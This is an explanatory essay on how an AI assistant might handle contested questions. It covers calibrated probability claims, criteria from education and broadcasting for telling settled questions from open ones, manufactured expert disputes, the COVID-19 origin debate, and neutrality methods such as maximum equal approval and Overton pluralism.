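Here is how an assistant might apply all this to the question "Will raising the minimum wage cost jobs?" The study and all the figures are invented, and a real assistant would have to use current research.

> A small rise in the minimum wage probably won't eliminate many jobs. I think there's about an 80% chance that a 5% rise would reduce the number of low-paid jobs by less than 1% over two years. For a 40% rise in an area where wages are already low, I'd give only a 55% chance that losses would stay below 5%, which is close to not knowing. The best evidence against my view is a study of a large city-wide rise, which found that employers kept their staff but cut hours by 6%, a loss that counting jobs would miss. Some employers may also take longer than two years to automate. I'd be less confident if studies that measured hours, or ran for longer, found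 bigger losses after small rises, or if the minimum wage in your area is already close to what most workers there earn. Where do you live, and how big is the proposed rise?

The first estimate gives the size of the rise, the kind of job and a period, so someone could later check it against research. If the assistant made many claims at 80% confidence and fewer than 65% of them held up, it would have done better to say 50% each time. The assistant gives a number with the word "probably", so a user is less likely to misunderstand how likely it means. The answer is fairly short because extra length could make it more convincing without making it more accurate.

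At 55%, the estimate for the large rise has nearly the same practical effect as a both-sides answer, but the user learns that the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. After a both-sides answer, they might wonder whether the assistant was withholding a view. The assistant could add that the economists in Koehler's panel were also divided about the federal minimum wage, as long as it did not present their votes as the source of its percentages.

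Saying what would change the estimate lets the user test it. Suppose a careful new study of a 5% rise finds losses above 1%, and such a result is three times as likely if the assistant's claim is false as if it is true. The odds in favour of the claim fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so the assistant should lower its estimate from 80% to about 57%.

If the user instead replies, "I run a restaurant and that's nonsense", the assistant should still say 80%. If they add that every restaurant in town cut its evening shift after the last small rise, the assistant has some evidence to consider, but it should ask what else changed that year.

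## Which questions should get a verdict and how to treat the rest

An assistant can put a probability on whether a minimum wage rise will eliminate jobs, but not on whether the state should execute murderers, so it needs a rule for telling such questions apart. OpenAI and Anthropic have set their own rules, but philosophers of education have worked on the problem for longer, because teachers must also decide which questions to leave open.

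### Rules for the classroom

In 1971 the education theorist Charles Bailey proposed that a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, objects that whether the Holocaust happened would then be a suitable subject for classroom debate, because some people deny it. In 2014, some 13- and 14-year-olds in California were given a school assignment on whether the Holocaust had happened or was propaganda.

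Robert Dearden's stricter *epistemic criterion*, from 1981, treats a question as open if people can hold opposing views on it without those views being "contrary to reason". Dearden used "reason" to mean the knowledge, standards of evidence and methods of checking that people have developed so far, so a question can close over time. People could once reasonably disagree about the far side of the Moon, but spacecraft have since photographed it.

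Michael Hand defended this rule in 2008. As Anders and Shudak explain in *Criteria for Controversy* (2016), Hand thinks education should above all develop rational thought, so teachers should encourage students to accept a claim only if the evidence for it is good enough. A teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree gives students the impression that agreement matters more than evidence in deciding what to believe. Users could get the same impression from an assistant that presents both sides of every heated question.

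Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a *political criterion*, which treats a question as open if it is still in live public dispute. According to *Engaging controversy in the classroom* (2021), a teacher's summary of their argument, they look for questions that appear on ballots or in courts, party platforms or legislatures, because students need practice with the debates they will face as citizens. Immigration quotas are open by this test, and women's right to vote is closed. Some questions are shifting between open and closed, as same-sex marriage was in the United States when Hess and McAvoy wrote.

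Hess and McAvoy don't apply this test to settled facts. They tell teachers to rely on experts there, because a teacher who treats a settled factual question as open asks students to take seriously evidence that researchers know to be false. The philosopher Emily Robertson similarly puts disputes between experts and the public in a separate category, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. An assistant could follow both rules, treating whether to adopt a carbon tax as an open question and human-caused warming as settled.

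The epistemic criterion is hard to apply directly because someone has to judge what is contrary to reason. Anders and Shudak suggest a more practical test, in which a question is open if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree on the answer. An assistant can often look up whether those experts agree.

### Due impartiality and due weight

British broadcasters must show *due impartiality*. Their broadcasting code, quoted in Shapiro's *Special Interests and the Media* (2014), requires them to include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give those views due weight. "Due" means suited to the subject, so broadcasters need not give every view equal time. The BBC stated explicitly in its revised 2010 guidelines that minority views need not get the same weight as the prevailing consensus. In 2018 it told its journalists that they did not have to include outright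 deniers of climate change to be impartial.

The rule allows a verdict but has no criteria for when to give one, so BBC journalists could apply it boldly to American politicians and cautiously to British ones, as they did in 2019 and 2020.

Under Wikipedia's more specific rule of *due weight*, editors should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, whatever the public or the editors believe. The article on the Earth therefore doesn't present a flat Earth as a rival theory, and it wouldn't have to even if a third of the public believed in it. The difficulty is deciding which sources are reliable and which views are too marginal to include. Wikipedia's editors can argue about that for months on an article's discussion page, but as Stray and colleagues point out, an AI system has to decide for whatever question a user asks.

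### How an interest group can manufacture a dispute

If public dispute is enough to make a question count as open, an interest group can reopen a settled question by paying people to dispute it. In 1998 a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, outlined a plan to recruit and train five independent scientists for media work. One of its measures of success was the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. The tobacco industry had already formed a "Scientific Witness Team" to contest research on second-hand smoke. Until 1979 the New York Times routinely quoted the tobacco industry as the other side on whether smoking causes cancer.

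Shapiro, an economist, built a model of how interest groups exploit balanced reporting. In the model, a journalist asks a randomly chosen expert about a factual question, then asks the interest group that dislikes the answer for a reply. If the group has hired its own expert, the story includes both views. A voter reads the story and chooses a policy between 0 and 1, where one group wants 0 and the other wants 1.

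Experts lose standing among colleagues when they work for a group that the rest of the profession disagrees with, so they charge that group more. If the extra cost is high enough, groups hire experts only when the profession really is divided. Balanced reporting works well in this case, because the voter can adopt a view that appears alone and choose ½ when two views appear.

But a group facing a united profession may still decide to pay for an expert. That expert turns a one-sided story into a two-sided one, which moves the voter from the end of the scale the group opposes to the middle. If moving the policy all the way is worth £100 million to the group, moving it halfway is worth £50 million, so the group won't pay £60 million for an expert. If moving it all the way is worth £10 billion, the group will pay. Once both groups reason like this, every story has two sides and the voter learns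 nothing from them.

Shapiro shows that this breakdown is unavoidable when the stakes are high and experts are likely to agree. When experts usually agree, voters have good reason to trust a view that appears unopposed, so each group gains more by making unfavourable views appear disputed.

The table shows the voter's error in different cases, measured as the average squared distance between the chosen policy and the best one. In the model, γ is the chance that a randomly chosen expert is right. Experts are either unanimous and right or evenly split, so γ = 0.9 means they agree on 80% of questions.

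| What the voter learns | Average error | Error when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because both sides always appear | ¼ | 0.25 |
| One random expert's opinion | γ(1 − γ) | 0.09 |
| Whether experts agree, and on what | (1 − γ)/2 | 0.05 |

After the breakdown, quoting one random expert informs the voter better than quoting both sides. Even an openly partisan reporter informs the voter at least as well as one random quote does. This reporter leaves out the opposition whenever the first expert gives the answer the reporter wanted, so a voter who sees two views can infer that the first expert gave a different answer.

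The voter does best by learning how far experts agree. Shapiro's journalist can't provide that after one phone call, but an assistant that searches reviews and surveys often can. It still has to choose its sources carefully, because interest groups can publish material for assistants to find as easily as they once briefed reporters, so the number of web pages on each side of a question is a poor measure of expert opinion.

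Shapiro also found that Americans who followed more news were no more likely to believe in climate change, although they knew more about politics and science in general. This is consistent with the model, but it doesn't show that paid experts were the reason. The model assumes that experts are right when they all agree, but they can still be wrong.

### The origin of COVID-19

Twenty-seven scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* in February 2020 that condemned as conspiracy theories any suggestions that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. The letter did not mention that an organisation led by one of them had funded coronavirus research at a laboratory in Wuhan, the city where the outbreak began. In early 2021, a joint team from the World Health Organization and China called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". From February to May that year, Facebook removed posts claiming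 that the virus was man-made.

An assistant that followed the apparent consensus of 2020 about the origin of COVID-19 would have treated an open question as settled. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that the available evidence pointed towards animals as the source, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided all the information the group had requested, including genetic sequences from early patients and details of safety at the Wuhan laboratories.

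Bailey's rule and the political criterion would have kept this question open from the start, but only because people were arguing about it, and people also argue about whether vaccines cause autism. The epistemic criterion would have kept it open because the records most likely to settle it were missing, which is a better reason. The test of expert agreement would have worked only if the assistant had checked what the agreement was based on. A letter with 27 signatures doesn't show what a whole profession thinks, and agreement is weak evidence when no expert has seen the decisive records or when dissent could damage a career.

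A question can be open even when the evidence favours one answer. An assistant could say that nobody has established the virus's origin, report that the WHO's group leaned towards animals in 2025 while some intelligence agencies leaned towards a laboratory, and list the missing records. It should also distinguish an engineered virus from a natural one that escaped during research, because evidence against the first isn't always evidence against the second. Facebook's rule concerned claims that the virus was man-made, but readers could easily have taken it as a judgement on any laboratory accident.

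### Which mistake costs more

Any rule for separating settled questions from open ones will sometimes misclassify a question, and the harm depends on which error it makes. If an assistant treats a settled question as open, a parent may leave a child unprotected against measles. Treating an open question as settled may discourage people from investigating it, and users who see the verdict reversed may distrust later verdicts, even correct ones.

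Let *q* be the probability that a question is settled. Let *A* be the harm from presenting a settled question as open, and *B* the harm from giving a firm verdict on an open one. The verdict does less expected harm when *q* × *A* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *B*, which means when:

*q* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

If wrongly giving a verdict and wrongly withholding one are equally bad, the assistant should give the verdict when it is more than 50% sure that the question is settled. If wrongly giving one is four times as bad, it should be more than 80% sure, and if it is 19 times as bad, more than 95% sure. Few users will do anything differently today because of the answer to how COVID-19 originated, so waiting does them little harm and the assistant should be very sure before giving a verdict.

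If *A* is very large, the formula can favour a firm verdict on weak evidence, but the assistant still shouldn't overstate the facts. If there is a 30% chance that a batch of baby milk is contaminated, the assistant can tell the parent not to use it and also say that the contamination is unconfirmed. A weight-of-evidence answer reduces both kinds of harm, so it is a sensible choice for questions near the boundary.

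### Who should decide

Dearden recognised that serious people may disagree about whether a question is settled or controversial. He wondered whether the answer would then depend on who had the power to enforce it, and whether a vote or a panel of experts could do better. He offered no solution, remarking only that people usually agree about what is controversial.

Bertucio thinks the problem is worse for moral questions, because people no longer share standards for judging moral arguments. If so, anyone who calls a moral question closed is only announcing which side has won, and Dearden's rule turns back into Bailey's. Hand is more optimistic. He thinks conscientious people have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good. He is right about many cases, such as slavery, but an assistant doesn't need help with those.

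Some philosophers would limit the epistemic criterion to conclusions that politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023) replies in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them. A simpler objection for factual questions is that a group's refusal to accept a finding doesn't change the evidence for it.

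No single group should decide alone which questions get a verdict. Developers have customers and governments to please, governments have policies to defend, experts can treat a question as settled too soon, and interest groups can pay to create a public dispute. *AI’s Political Architecture* proposes that developers document when a model stays neutral, when it asserts a factual conclusion and how it handles uncertainty. Outside organisations would check whether the developer had explained this clearly, without imposing their own verdicts. The developer would still decide, but critics could at least challenge how it classified a particular question.

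### The death penalty

On the factual side of the death penalty debate, researchers don't know whether executions deter murder. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that the existing studies could not show whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. An assistant should say so, because citing one study that found deterrence and one that didn't might make users think they could reasonably pick either.

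The evidence on wrongful convictions is firmer. Since 1973, American authorities have exonerated more than 200 people who had been sentenced to death, so an assistant can state as fact that courts sometimes condemn innocent people. The number of innocent people executed is harder to establish, because courts seldom re-examine a case after the prisoner is dead.

These facts don't settle whether some murderers deserve to die, or whether any benefit could justify the risk of executing an innocent person. An assistant has no survey or experiment to consult on these questions.

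An AI advisor can treat some moral questions as closed, as OpenAI does with genocide and slavery. Anders and Shudak describe a rule, which Hand rejects, that closes a moral question whenever the public values of a liberal democracy imply an answer. The rule easily settles slavery. But those values change, as in Anders and Shudak's example of divorce, which went from clearly wrong to disputed to clearly acceptable. The rule also doesn't help much with the death penalty, because Britain has abolished it and the United States has not.

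### Maximum equal approval

For a moral question that remains open, the assistant has to present the disagreement fairly. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains why one suggested rule, that the assistant should avoid changing anyone's mind, would backfire. A developer could train a model to leave users' voting intentions unchanged, but the model would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade somebody.

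Stray's alternative is *maximum equal approval*, which Stray and colleagues later tested. For the death penalty, it works like this:

1. Ask people whether they favour the death penalty for murder, and divide them into two sides by their replies.
2. Show people on each side several possible answers from an assistant and measure how much they approve of each.
3. Discard any answer if another one gets more approval from one side and no less from the other.
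4. From the remaining answers, choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

The approval scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for keeping the death penalty | 80 | 40 | Remains, with a gap of 40 |
| Argues for abolition | 42 | 78 | Remains, with a gap of 36 |
| Gives the strongest case for each side | 68 | 66 | Chosen, with a gap of 2 |
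| Says only that people disagree | 55 | 55 | Discarded, because both sides prefer the answer above |

Without the third step, the empty answer would win because both sides rate it equally. The answers left after this step form a *Pareto frontier*, on which nobody can raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' scores, the method picks the answer on the frontier that minimises |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. With enough slightly different answers to choose from, the scores should be equal at exactly one point on the frontier.

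Stray and colleagues compared eight AI answers to each prompt. When they averaged the results over the prompts for each issue, GPT-5.4's both-sides answer was on the frontier for 17 of 20 issues and was the final choice for 12. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 60 out of 100 with both sides, though agreement was harder to reach on abortion and healthcare.

Opinions on the death penalty were only loosely related to the usual split between liberals and conservatives, so it mattered that people were divided by issue and not by party. An assistant that balanced Democratic against Republican arguments could miss much of the disagreement.

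Insisting on equality can lower one side's score a lot while barely raising the other's. Suppose one answer scores 50 with both sides and another scores 90 with supporters and 49 with opponents. Both are on the frontier, and the method picks the first, so supporters lose 40 points and opponents gain one. Stray and colleagues accept that other ways of weighing the sides may sometimes be better.

Both sides could also approve of an answer that is wrong, for example because it flatters them both. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from their opponents, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. The method is therefore safer once the assistant has settled the factual parts of a question by other means.

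### Overton pluralism

The *Overton window* is the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable at a given time. An answer achieves *Overton pluralism* if it includes every reasonable view in that range. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) score this by dividing the number of viewpoints an answer represents by the number they found among the public.

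The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each person three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped participants who voted alike. A viewpoint counted as represented if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

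Participants held six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), would score 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, so the same answer would score about 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39 on the first version and 0.48 on the second. Answers that represented only the most popular view on each question would have scored 0.524 on the second version, and just one model, DeepSeek V3, scored higher. The models therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group. All eight have since been superseded, so these scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

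Among the seven models that Westwood and his colleagues had also tested, those that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more politically slanted. Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but viewpoint coverage and perceived neutrality can easily diverge, because a bland centrist answer may seem neutral while leaving out most of what people believe.

Coverage has other weaknesses as a goal. Adding a viewpoint never lowers the score, although it makes the answer longer and may annoy people who hold the other views. A model could also add views that nobody holds, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking that real people support or can defend them. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* also reports that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief, which is when the user may most need to hear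 the others.

### Why neutrality can only be approximated

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no method can make an assistant fully neutral, because even a moderate position is a position and a commitment to tolerance favours some values over others. Silence isn't neutral either, because it tends to help whichever side is stronger. They add that nobody can fully verify neutrality, since nobody can foresee all of an answer's effects or be certain of the developer's intentions.

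They conclude that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, and that each way of doing so has drawbacks. Refusing to answer doesn't openly favour a side, but it may stop members of a minority from learning their rights. An assistant can avoid a question by giving a related fact, but that can also seem to take a side. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that schools now get 30%, it may seem to endorse 30%.

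Another approximation is *reasonable pluralism*, which means presenting all the reasonable views. Fisher and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Developers could also label an answer's bias, give every user the same answer whatever their background, or let users choose among assistants with different leanings.

The table shows how three of these approaches decide which views to include.

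| | Maximum equal approval | Overton pluralism | Reasonable pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a side | Groups with enough members | Groups that hold a distinct acceptable view | Whoever holds a view that the developer considers reasonable |
| Small minorities | Count as much as the majority if they qualify as a side | Count equally or by size, depending on the version of the score | May be left out to keep the answer short |
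| Extreme views | Included if enough people hold them, except in cases such as incitement to violence | Included if many people agree with them or some evidence supports them | Excluded if unreasonable |
| What could favour the status quo | Current opinion determines the sides | Current opinion determines the window | Current ideas of what is reasonable |

The cutoff for including a minority view is partly arbitrary. Stray and colleagues suggest a method in which it depends on how many sides an answer has room for. If there is room for four, any sufficiently united group with at least a quarter of the population is guaranteed a place. A group with 10% has no guarantee, however good its arguments are.

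All three approaches can favour the status quo because they start from what people believe now. A survey of voters in Virginia in 1800 would have made slavery a question with two legitimate sides and left out enslaved people. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval helps a less powerful minority by giving it as much say as the majority, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information. These are good replies, but only for groups that the survey includes.

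The effect also depends on the country. A both-sides answer on the death penalty gives a hearing to abolitionists in countries that execute people and to supporters of execution in countries that don't. A refusal gives neither group a hearing, so it favors the status quo more than a both-sides answer does in either kind of country.

### Whether to state a moral view

An assistant could also present the disagreement fairly and then say what it thinks. In 1986 the education scholar Thomas Kelly argued that teachers should handle controversial issues this way, stating their own views openly while making sure that opposing views get a fair hearing. He called this *committed impartiality*.

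On the death penalty, an assistant following Kelly might add: "I lean towards abolition, because no court can reverse an execution. If you think some murderers deserve to die, you could accept every fact I've given and still disagree." The user can see which reason mattered most to the assistant and decide whether it should.

Advisors have the strongest reason to be open about their views when they would otherwise influence people without their knowledge. Hess and McAvoy describe a teacher, Joel Kushner, who asked students to debate whether American interrogators should use torture, then realised that his choice of materials had steered them towards saying no. Hess and McAvoy considered this manipulation because he had presented the question as open. If he had stated his view, his students could at least have looked for what the materials left out. AI assistants can influence people in the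 same way, since even accurate summaries of a historical event can shift readers' opinions.

Professional reticence has a different justification, which is that it helps keep the trust of people who disagree politically. Patients with opposing politics can use the same doctor partly because the doctor doesn't comment on how they vote. An assistant that volunteers a view on the death penalty may lose some users' trust on medical questions too. Fisher and colleagues add that neutrality respects people's freedom to make up their own minds when nobody can be sure which view is best.

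Kelly's argument about teachers also applies only partly to AI assistants. A teacher shares a view with perhaps 30 students, who have other teachers and can watch classmates argue back, while an assistant may give the same view to millions of people in private. Students can also ask about the life and education that shaped a teacher's convictions, but an assistant's moral leanings come from its training, and its developer may be unable to explain them.

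These differences favour withholding a view when a user has asked only for the arguments. They matter less when the user asks, "What do you think?", because the user has then invited the influence and can compare the view with the reasons for it.
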